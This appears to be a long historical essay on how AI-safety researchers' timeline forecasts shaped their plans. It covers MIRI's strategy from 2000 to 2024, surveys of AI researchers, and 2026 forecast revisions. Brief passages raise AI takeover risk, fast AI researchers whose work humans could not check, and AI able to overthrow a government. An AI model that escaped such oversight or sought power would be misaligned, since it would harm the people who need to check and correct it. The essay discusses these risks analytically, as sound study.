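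Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from researchers at the Oxford institute, and the median guesses for the three ratios in his first model were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying them makes extra work on early AI about three times as valuable as extra work on later AI. His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so an early boost keeps growing, and it makes work on later AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. Only five to eight people guessed each number, and their guesses for the last ratio in the first model ranged from 1.4 to 30. He concluded that neither case was overwhelmingly more important, and leaned weakly toward giving early AI more attention.

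Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the now common view that short timelines deserve most of the effort. Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses "leverage" to mean the impact effort would have if a given timeline turned out to be right. The paper compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

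The case for focusing on short timelines is that fewer people are prepared for them and AI is more likely to escape human control. But longer timelines leave time for money, staff and knowledge to build up. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued, its resources would be two to six times their 2027 level by 2035, and about six to fifty-five times that level by 2045. Over the longer period, a movement could also lose its money, values or momentum.

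Forethought adds that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, which the early writers' race between safety and capabilities leaves out. Two of its researchers estimated that a future without a takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They also rated 2035 above 2045, because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045. An experienced researcher would therefore need to reduce takeover risk by about 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline to match a one-point reduction on the 2035 timeline.

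Forethought thinks that people who can start technical or policy work immediately probably meet that threshold, so they should concentrate on the short timeline. It thinks donors should focus on a date closer to 2035, because new projects need time to absorb large sums and because money might later pay for AI systems to do research. The longest timeline looks best for work on improving the future after people have avoided a takeover. The researchers call the note rough and say that if they had made their estimates on a different day, the short timeline could easily have come out ahead in value.

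Forethought's division of labour is much like Ord's, with growth and money for a long wait and direct research for a short one. But Ord planned around a wait of 25 to 35 years, while Forethought's "long" timeline ends less than 20 years after its note appeared.

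## What did they say they would do if AI came sooner or later?

Between 2010 and 2013, several people at or close to the Singularity Institute said how their plans would depend on when they expected AI to arrive. If they expected it sooner, they would put more into safety research straight away, and if later, more into training people and addressing other dangers. None of them proposed slowing AI down if it was coming early. These were mostly quick replies in online discussions, so they are better evidence of what people believed than of what they would have done.

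### If AI was seventy years away

When Carl Shulman put his median estimate for AI near the end of the century in January 2013, Yudkowsky described what he would do if he agreed. He would "breathe a huge sigh of relief" and spend almost all his current time and funding on launching the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a group that teaches people to reason better. He would write much more about biological catastrophes and global warming, and he would upgrade his cryonics coverage, which pays for freezing his body after death in the hope of later revival. He might still work on Friendly AI, since he was unusually well suited to it, but he would write mainly for his successors.

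On a long timeline, he would therefore have moved most of his effort away from immediate safety research. CFAR might have trained some future safety researchers, but they would have needed years to produce anything. The following year, Toby Ord similarly advised recruiting first and leaving most of the technical work for later.

Yudkowsky was reacting to a date he did not believe, but dates also affected what he did. Later in 2013, he dismissed timing the intelligence explosion as a distraction. A commenter reminded him that he had sometimes said the date affected how he divided resources between CFAR and MIRI, and suggested making the calculation public. Yudkowsky conceded the point and said that he and his colleagues were still struggling to put such things into words, so the date was influencing how they used their resources before anyone had written down where it came from.

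### If AI was twelve years away

In July 2013, just after one of MIRI's research workshops, Luke Muehlhauser mentioned in a LessWrong comment that his median estimate for AI's arrival was about 2065, assuming science did not come to a general halt. He had given no year of his own in his article two months earlier, and his median was thirty years later than Yudkowsky's.

Muehlhauser had not changed this estimate in response to news from AI research, because the field was advancing about as fast as he expected. He had made it slightly later after learning how badly elites had handled the causes of the 2008 financial crisis, which led him to expect less economic growth.

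A reader who was thinking of donating to MIRI expected AI in about 2025, so they found the date "startling and disturbing". They doubted that MIRI would do what was necessary in the next ten years if its director thought AI was five decades away.

The reader based the date on OpenCog, an open-source project led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. OpenCog's design for general AI existed mostly on paper. The reader thought that current staff and funding could turn it into working software in about ten years, or fifteen allowing for the usual delays, and expected new money to bring the date forward. The result might be a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise to superhuman intelligence. The reader asked Muehlhauser how MIRI's priorities would change if it accepted this prediction.

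Muehlhauser replied that if MIRI had believed this a year and a half earlier, it would have dropped long-term investments such as CFAR and research on forecasting and strategy. It would have made the best case it could that AI was very near, presented it to every wealthy person it knew, and used the money to hire the best mathematicians willing to work on Friendly AI. It would have done "almost nothing else but in-house FAI research". He added that Yudkowsky and others might have different ideas.

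Yudkowsky gave Shulman almost the opposite answer. He said nearly everything would go to CFAR if AI were seventy years away, while nearly everything would go to research and nothing to CFAR if it were twelve years away.

Muehlhauser did not say his emergency plan would work, and it probably wouldn't have, because AI in 2025 would have come twelve years before the research finishes in the worked example. If Yudkowsky was right that safety research needed a long chain of discoveries, a burst of hiring would not have sped it up much.

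Muehlhauser also had a reason to tell a reader who might donate that early AI made MIRI more important. He said that the sooner the reader expected AI, the more critical it was to fund whoever was working on Friendly AI, "and right now that means MIRI". But he still disputed the reader's forecast, calling OpenCog "pretty unpromising" and wishing he had a practical way to bet against an AI apocalypse in the 2020s. He also told the reader that persuading MIRI to take early AI more seriously could be useful, because MIRI's beliefs about when AI would arrive already affected some of what it did.

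The reader expected AI sooner than anyone else in the discussion but still did not think it could be slowed, because the components of general AI, such as machine learning and planning, were too profitable to stop. The reader compared stopping them to outlawing fertilizer because someone could make a bomb out of it.

The reader wanted MIRI to do a different kind of safety research. It would examine existing AI projects, estimate which ones might lead to a hard takeoff, and work out procedures to reduce their risk without guaranteeing safety. The reader argued that abstract work on a provably safe design had "zero utility until it is finished", and doubted that anyone would finish it in time. Muehlhauser's plan did not answer this criticism, because it was for more people to do the kind of research MIRI was already doing.

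### What "crunch" meant in 2010

LessWrong readers had discussed a similar case in 2010. One commenter had assumed AI was about fifty years away, and another replied with a link to a post in which Shane Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year. The first commenter agreed that fifteen years would make a difference, and that Yudkowsky would then be right that they should be in "crunch" mode, which the commenter described as "amassing resources specifically directed at future FAI research". Even in a crunch, the idea was to gather people and money for research, some of which would happen later. The commenter also saw a shortage of concrete problems to work on.

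The same commenter gave only about a 5% chance that mainstream scientists had overlooked a large probability of superhuman AI within fifteen years. A third participant, closer to the institute, thought the crunch did not depend on a median of 2025, because even with a median of 2050, a lot of probability fell in the first fifteen years. A 15% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2020 "just feels very different" from a 0.5% chance, because donors no longer have to bet on a tiny probability of an enormous benefit.

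This is a better guide than any of their median forecasts to why people at the institute wanted to start. In another discussion from before the name change, someone who knew the staff wrote that most long-serving members expected AI 15 to 20 years later than the commenter did, but that "everyone is still pretty worried about AI-soon, no matter the probability". Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon also said in 2012 that funding safety research implies that AI "might be coming soon".

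Secrecy was the nearest these discussions came to slowing AI. In 2010 one of the institute's defenders argued that whoever made the decisive breakthrough in AI should not publish it, because publishing it would make an unsafe AI more likely to arrive before a safe one. In July 2013 MIRI was also debating whether to publish a result from its workshop. A visitor to the institute had been surprised at how much people there emphasized preventing unfriendly AI rather than creating a friendly one, so some of them may have talked about prevention more than the institute's writings suggest.

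### More time would have allowed other designs

The time available also affected which kind of AI MIRI hoped someone would build. In the October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Holden Karnofsky preferred a design that resembled Google Maps. It would list steps a person could take and predict their results, and the person would decide what to do. Yudkowsky thought a system with no goals of its own might be possible, but only with about fifty more years of work than Friendly AI would need.

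His reason was that he expected people to build advanced AI with the help of its earlier versions. He did not see how a system without goals could have design goals, so he thought it could not help design its successor, and programmers would have to understand and write the whole mind themselves. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt were less convinced, since programmers already used helpful tools without goals, such as compilers and proof assistants.

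Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky was ruling out the goal-free design only because something easier would happen first. Yudkowsky replied, "More or less, yes," and added that people could do almost anything in 200 years. Muehlhauser said that several approaches would become possible if they could "convince the whole world to stop building AI" and then proceed as safely and slowly as possible.

Both men could therefore see what a halt would gain them, but they planned as if nobody would agree to one. A long timeline alone would hardly have been enough, because if Friendly AI took thirty years from 2013, the goal-free design would have been ready in about 2093, ten years after Shulman's median.

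### Was it too early to start?

Other people thought AI was distant and concluded that research could wait. In a 2013 LessWrong discussion of MIRI's chances of success, a MIRI research fellow said that Bill Gates and Peter Norvig, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, had considered the risk from AI but thought it was too early to act. The fellow expected such people to take up the problem if they saw AI as close or were building it themselves. A large part of the AI field might then solve in a few years what would take a small group decades.

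The fellow also thought that AI could do much of the work. Suppose that 10 to 50 people can solve AI safety and build AI in less than fifty years. Then 100 to 500 AIs that are only slightly smarter than people, but run 1,200 times as fast, should be able to do it in less than a month. Having more workers is not essential to this argument, because even a chain of steps that took one person fifty years would take such an AI

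$$\frac{50\times 365}{1200}\approx 15\ \text{days}.$$

If that is right, safety research depends much less on having decades before AI arrives and much more on what people do in the first months afterward.

Wei Dai, who thought the hardest part of the problem was philosophical, was not persuaded. An AI of this kind might be much better at technical work than at philosophy, and so do more to improve AI's abilities than to make it safe. And if it did fifty years of work in a month, people would have very little time to check what it was doing. The fellow admitted that the approach was risky, and thought the biggest challenge was getting rival developers to cooperate for long enough.

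*Will AGI surprise the world?* similarly predicts that AI experts will handle the problem much better when more of the leading ones think AI is near. But it also predicts that governments and industry leaders will generally know AI is coming and still fail to fund or coordinate the necessary work.

Yudkowsky expected less from the experts too. In the October conversation, Steinhardt suggested that people would have strong incentives to work out how to give an AI the right goals before it became superhuman. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt did not know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he believed "that's still going to be true in 30 years". He wanted MIRI to do the research because civilization was not handling the problem and he did not expect that to change, which is a reason to start whether AI is ten or fifty years away.

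To justify waiting, Gates and Norvig, at least as the fellow described them, had to be fairly confident that AI would come late. MIRI could justify starting with much less confidence about the date. It needed only a real chance that AI would come early and a suspicion that nobody else would prepare for it.

### Yudkowsky's plan in 2000

Around 2000, Yudkowsky expected AI much sooner than he did in 2013, and he wanted to build it quickly. Timelines records that he published *The Plan to Singularity* on January 1, 2000, a few months before he co-founded the institute. In 2001 the institute announced that it was developing Flare, a programming language meant to help create superhuman AI, but it cancelled the project in 2003.

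Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to realize that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. If it would, there was good reason to build it quickly, but otherwise someone had to work out how to make it do so before building it.

By 2013 he had changed his mind about both the danger of superhuman AI and when it would arrive, so the comparison does not fully separate the effects of the two. But a later date alone cannot explain why he put safety first, because someone who thinks that superhuman AI will be good and is still far away has every reason to work harder on building it. His new belief about the danger is a much better explanation.

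The institute's spending took longer to change. Yudkowsky had published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, but the institute was still paying for capabilities research in 2008, five years after he had recognized the danger. That year it gave a grant to help found OpenCog, the project that the reader in 2013 expected to produce AI by about 2025. Goertzel was the institute's director of research when it made the grant, and he stepped down in 2010.

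### Starting without expecting to finish

Multifoliaterose, a LessWrong commenter who wrote several critical posts about the institute in 2010, thought it had almost no chance of success, partly because AI researchers seemed to agree that general AI was far out of reach. The critic compared it to a hypothetical institute founded in the 1800s to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians did not prove until the 1990s. Such an institute, the critic thought, would probably have contributed nothing decisive. But when someone asked whether work on Friendly AI should wait until AI was within reach, the critic said no, because the possible benefit was enormous even though the chance of success was very small.

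MIRI's research fellow made a similar argument in 2013 with better odds. The fellow thought that MIRI's existence had reduced the risk of an existential catastrophe, though by less than ten percentage points, and that this was easily worth the money. For comparison, most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine will not invent one, and people had spent more than $100 million on asteroids, although the yearly chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs was about one in 100 million.

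Suppose this money eliminated a century of asteroid risk, or about one chance in a million. At the same price per unit of risk, the $1.75 million the two institutes spent on AI safety in 2014 would have been worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by one in 57 million. Nobody could measure an effect that small, and many people distrust arguments that rely on such numbers. But the calculation shows that a donor could support the research while expecting it to fail.

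Anyone who hoped to finish the research needed much more time. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes Yudkowsky as no longer believing that civilization as it stands would solve the problem with "30-50 years of hard work". He thought people would first have to become more intelligent. His "no longer" suggests that he once thought thirty to fifty years might be enough. Thirty years of work starting in 2013 would have ended in 2043, and by his median at the time, AI was more likely than not to arrive before then.

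## How have expected dates moved since, and how have the old forecasts fared?

In 2016 AI researchers expected human-level AI in about 2061, and in 2022 in about 2060. Little more than a year later they expected it in 2047. By November 2026 some prominent forecasters expected AI to match the best human experts by 2030, although an expert panel's median forecast that spring was 2050. The 2012–13 survey's median of 2040 lies between those two dates, and nobody can yet say whether it was right.

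### Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2023

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 2016 survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. 352 of the 1,634 people contacted replied. The survey's definition of HLMI was much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

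The 21-year gap between 2040 and 2061 seems to come more from the choice of respondents than from the stricter definition. A stricter definition should produce later dates, but Walsh's 2017 survey kept the easier definition and also found a median of 2061.

Researchers' 2016 forecasts for HLMI varied with where they had studied as undergraduates, but not with their seniority or citations. Those who had studied in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. It is hard to think of any difference in what the two groups knew about AI that would justify a 44-year gap.

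*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from late 2019, which gave an expected date of 2060. Some respondents had also answered in 2016, and their expected date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to mean much.

Grace's team repeated its survey in 2022, with about 700 participants according to AI Impacts, and again in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which drew 2,778 replies from authors at six venues, a response rate of 15%.

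| Year of survey | Replies | All tasks, 10% chance | All tasks, 50% chance | All occupations, 10% chance | All occupations, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 700 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The wider choice of venues probably does not explain the 13-year drop, because respondents from the original two venues gave much the same answers as everyone else in 2023. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 since the previous round is a more likely cause. Strangely, though, the expected dates for the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both rounds moved only one year earlier on average.

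The drop also looks smaller as a change in probability. Interpolating between the 10% and 50% dates from 2022 gives a 33% chance of HLMI by 2047, so researchers' estimate for that year rose from about a third to a half. The date for all occupations fell by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116, and the same calculation gives a rise from 33% to 50% for 2116. When people spread their probability over a century or more, a modest change of opinion moves the median by decades.

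Some of the precision comes from the analysis. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must make several judgements when they fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

The form of the question also made a large difference. In 2023, half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and their combined 50% date was 17 years away. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within fixed numbers of years, and their combined 50% date was 34 years away. Müller and Bostrom had used only the first version, which leads to earlier dates. In 2023, that version gave a combined 50% date of 2040, the same as in 2012–13, although the 2023 date was for a machine that could do everything.

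### Every task, or every occupation?

In each round, Grace and her colleagues asked some respondents instead when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The expected date was 77 years later than the one for HLMI in the 2016 round, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. These gaps are hard to explain, because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.

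Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between the answers to the two questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about actual jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. They may also have thought more about physical work, or about whether employers would use the machines, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible.

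The answers about jobs were inconsistent with one another. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers in 109 years, but to replace everyone, including AI researchers, in 104. The groups were small, but the result is strange for any group with a settled view of when AI will arrive. Someone planning safety research from the 2016 survey could have concluded that there were 45 years left or 122, depending on which question they read.

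### The forecasts of 2026

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given in April and May by a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that a system existed that met the institute's definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

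The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, but both dates assume that it happens before 2100, which each group gave an 80% chance. The experts' overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%, half of 80%, which would put their unconditional median in the late 2050s.

The panel's short-term forecasts already looked slow. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organization METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

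In November, several forecasters moved their dates much earlier after METR had spent three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this amounts to a speed-up of about 1.7 times due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

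They now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI that it would rather keep than the world's best human research team, unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate of the overall speed-up at one company. That estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

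The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view by a different argument. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He was struck by how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics, where a computer or an expert can check whether an answer is right.

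Toby Ord had objected that AI was learning to prove things but showed little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want new concepts, but AI companies mostly want methods that make training more efficient, and they can find those by trying a great many ideas and measuring the results.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this process would go so far. In the discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He disagrees with faster forecasts mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. He sees a 10–20% chance that such self-improvement will lead to an enormous jump in ability within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters who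 revised their dates after METR's report, puts the chance above 50%.

Paul Christiano, who had argued with Yudkowsky about economic growth in 2013, was also worried about the next few months. In Patel's episode *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz collects other revisions from the same weeks and notes that many sceptics remain.

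Recent experience favours the faster forecasts, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd himself had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

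Most of these forecasts were about test scores and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by this point. Underestimating test scores is therefore a reason to forecast broad automation earlier, but we can't tell from it how much earlier.

### What "short" used to mean

Ord thinks people should stop choosing between short and long timelines. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. His median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

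Ord illustrates how little a single year conveys with a forecast Kokotajlo made before METR's report. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Anyone who heard "2030" and expected a date between 2029 and 2031 would have badly misunderstood him.

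The wide range of possible dates also affects which projects are worth starting. Ord gives about a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He thinks governments should prepare more for an early arrival, but specialists in AI risk may already focus on it too much and neglect work that takes years to pay off, such as founding a research field.

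Experts' disagreement is a good reason for a broad distribution, but it doesn't determine where that distribution should be centered. Forecasts have moved much earlier as a group. On the prediction site Metaculus, the average expected wait for general AI fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period.

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed along with the forecasts. Ord cites an essay by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, on how people used the terms before ChatGPT. Short timelines then meant something like 10 to 20 years, and people who held them argued that preparation might take a long time and should begin at once. People with long timelines saw no sign that AI would arrive in the next thirty years and thought it was too early to work on controlling it. Now a short timeline is often under five years, and some defenders of long timelines expect human-level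 AI in 10 or 20 years.

Yudkowsky's median in 2013 was 22 years away, just too far to count as a short timeline by the older usage. His reasons for starting research were also those Toner associates with short timelines. Erdil's median of 2040 is 14 years away, which makes him one of the more cautious forecasters in 2026, but a median 14 years away would have seemed short in 2013.

### Scoring the 2012–13 dates

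HLMI did not arrive by 2022, which is unsurprising because the survey gave it only a 10% chance of arriving by then. Interpolating between that date and 2040, the survey's 50% date, gives about a 19% chance of HLMI by the end of 2026, so its absence is only weak evidence that the forecast was too early.

Suppose someone had adopted the survey's dates in 2013 and then learned only that HLMI had not arrived by the end of 2026. Removing the 19% probability the survey gave to arrival by then, and dividing the rest in half, gives a new median of about 2048. Anyone who started with the survey's dates and still gives a median of 2040 or earlier must think that progress since 2013 has exceeded the respondents' expectations by enough to offset the delay.

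Good evidence of that comes from mathematics. In 2023, researchers expected it to be 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that in a further round of the survey in December 2024, more than a thousand researchers gave a median date of about 2054. OpenAI's models solved the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, in 88 hours. Todd had given this kind of result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

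AI research may be the most important case, since AI that can do it might set off an intelligence explosion. In 2016, survey respondents' median forecasts for when machines could replace AI researchers ranged from 80 to 124 years away, depending on where respondents had studied. According to Anthropic figures that Patel cites, the company's AI, Claude, led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This is still well short of replacing the researchers, but it is hard to reconcile with a wait of 80 years or more.

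However, a machine that can solve a problem that defeated mathematicians for decades far exceeds a typical human in only one profession, while Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI requires it to match a typical human in most professions. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel himself rejects the idea that current models can automate all white-collar work, because they lack basic abilities to learn. Many professions also involve physical work. Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed only by 2027, and the researchers of 2023 thought that AI was 17 years away from wiring a new house.

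The definition may never give a clear result, because people could disagree for years about whether a machine had mastered "most" professions. Ord compares the approach of general AI to walking up a mountain into a cloud, which is easy to see from below, though the hikers cannot say exactly when they entered it. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best current systems already count as artificial general intelligence. Ord would set a higher standard, but he agrees that this is debatable.

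Yudkowsky's median of 2035 will turn out to be closer than Shulman's 2083 if human-level AI arrives before 2059, the midpoint between them. Patel's, Erdil's and the median expert's dates are all before 2059, but the experts also gave a 20% chance that no such AI would arrive this century, so Shulman could still be right. His reasons have held up less well than his date. He had seen little sign that software was improving faster than before, but in 2023 most researchers said that progress in their area had sped up during their time in it.

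### Wrong about the date, or wrong about the route?

When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, respondents chose cognitive science more often than neural networks. Neural networks have since produced the systems that led forecasters to revise their dates. No respondent could have named the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, because it did not exist until 2017. If AI that can do most professions arrives in 2040, the survey's median date will have been exactly right, even though many respondents will have been wrong about how it would happen.

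The prospective MIRI donor who expected AI in about 2025 made the opposite mistake. The donor was counting on OpenCog, which did not become the basis of the leading systems. But by 2026 serious people were arguing about whether general AI had already arrived, so the donor's date was much more accurate than the reasoning behind it. Shane Legg better predicted how AI would develop. In 2009 he expected progress to come mostly from machine learning and cheaper computing, and his most likely year, 2025, now looks only a little early.

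If AI arrives earlier than safety researchers expected, they have less time, but what they have already learned still applies. If it arrives by a different route, they may have had as much time as they wanted but used it to study the wrong kind of system.

Sarah Constantin combined the two when she expected another AI winter, but only if AI was still many decades away. No winter has come yet. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue reached $100 billion by July 2026, several months before superforecasters had expected it to reach $90 billion. A winter could still come if AI is far off, so this does not refute Constantin. But safety researchers have not had the pause in AI progress that a winter might have given them.

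## What did the same people do when expected dates came closer?

When MIRI's staff began to expect AI sooner, they first tried to do safety research faster. They did this for several years and began campaigning for a halt to AI development only in 2023, after their main research program had failed and the public had started to worry about AI. Most of the leading AI companies kept the research-first strategy, but they plan to have AI systems do some of the research.

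### MIRI hurries its research, 2017–2020

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that senior staff now thought shorter timelines were more likely. Money and talent were flowing into AI, and groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI were openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Within months, DeepMind's AlphaGo had also gone from being unable to beat the weakest professional Go players to dominating the best. It did this with existing techniques, so MIRI lowered its estimate of how many new ideas AI still needed to rival people in other areas.

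Staff gave AGI by 2035 a "moderately higher probability" than they had a year or two earlier, but as a group they still saw a medium-to-high chance that nobody would have built it by then. In 2013 their founder, Yudkowsky, had a median estimate of about 2035, so the staff as a whole may only have reached the view he held then.

MIRI wanted better relations with existing AI organizations, especially OpenAI and DeepMind, because fewer new ones would enter the field before AGI arrived if AGI was closer. It also favoured research that could pay off sooner and that would apply to AI resembling the machine learning of the day. Its top priority was still research on alignment, the newer name for the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Nate Soares, the executive director, handed over administrative work to do more research himself.

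Soares also scored MIRI's recent progress on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). The area that scored 5 in both 2015 and 2016 included work on how to reason about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Value specification, the problem of giving an AI the right goals, scored 1 and then 2, and Soares expected it to score 1 again for 2017. Wei Dai had thought this part would be hardest.

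By the following year MIRI was in more of a hurry. Its *2018 Update* (2018) said that "haste is essential", because AGI was a likely cause of catastrophe and many of the staff were "somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent machine learning progress", though they were still quite uncertain how much time they had. MIRI had started several new lines of research, including a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that developers use to train neural networks. It hoped the alternative would produce AI whose workings people could understand.

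The new work involved building software, so MIRI could now use good engineers as well as the unusual kind of mathematician it had relied on before. Soares thought it "very possible" that they would clear up enough confusion about alignment before anyone built AGI. But he thought stating the problem precisely was "likely to be a serial challenge", since researchers could not resolve some confusions until they had resolved others. If so, hiring engineers would have helped less than he hoped. The post was partly meant to recruit people, which may have made it more optimistic.

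MIRI also decided to keep its results private unless it had a specific reason to publish them. One reason was that researchers could concentrate and work faster if they did not have to explain themselves to outsiders. Another was the old worry that insights about alignment might also help people build more capable AI. That worry is weaker if AGI is coming soon, because a new theory would have little time to influence capabilities research. But Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon, because his colleagues disagreed about when it would come.

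He also made clear that MIRI was "simply and only aiming to directly make research progress", not trying to persuade anyone, and that it left outreach to the many other people doing it. This is close to Muehlhauser's 2013 emergency plan for the case where AI was only twelve years away. MIRI also had much more money for the attempt. Its budget was $1.65 million in 2015, and it spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, though some of the increase paid for moving staff during the pandemic.

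In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He said they had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, considering how soon AGI might arrive and how difficult they thought alignment was.

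Soares was therefore judging the rate of progress against both the amount of work required and the expected date of AGI. The same rate might have been acceptable if AGI had been a century away, or if the problem had been easier. His answer was to look for better research. MIRI listed housing a wider range of approaches, committing to a new one, or reusing ideas from the failed program as possibilities, but did not list slowing AI.

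### From research to a global ban

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't "see a way out through hard work alone". During 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the decision in January 2024 in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. It would continue some research, but at a lower priority.

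By the fall of 2023, MIRI's staff expected AGI much sooner. In a poll of most of its researchers, the median answer was nine years away. The mean was higher, at 14.6 years, partly because one person answered 52.

Bourgon wrote that MIRI adopted the new strategy because "our hope in anyone finding technical solutions in time has declined" and because the "moderate success" of its communications had made that route look more promising. Until recently, he wrote, MIRI had seen more hope in a technical solution despite the lack of progress, because a binding international agreement was so obviously hard to get.

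"In time" could refer to an early deadline or to slow research. Elsewhere in the post, Bourgon said the situation was dire primarily because of the gap between what people knew about alignment and what they needed to know. He treated the new language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a further reason for pessimism, but noted that MIRI "already had short timelines" before they came out. So his explanation was mostly about the difficulty of the research, which the expected dates made urgent.

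The comments under the post help to separate the two. One commenter, defending MIRI's position, wrote that they would have been "much less gung-ho about government intervention" if they hadn't assumed that nobody would solve alignment in time. Another thought that people might solve it within ten years, perhaps much sooner. This commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, many of them with similar assumptions, and so considered their failure weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Although ten years is about as long as MIRI's researchers thought they had, the commenter wanted more people doing new research and worried about the growing push toward policy.

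People inside MIRI also disagreed with each other. In a footnote, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies over the next one to three years than from substantial regulation.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated both of Bourgon's reasons and added that a halt should last "long enough for the world to find some realistic path forward". In effect, governments would enforce the long wait that the early writers had hoped for. The next month, Duleba (2024) wrote more bluntly in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the most powerful countries should end frontier AI development everywhere "before it is too late".

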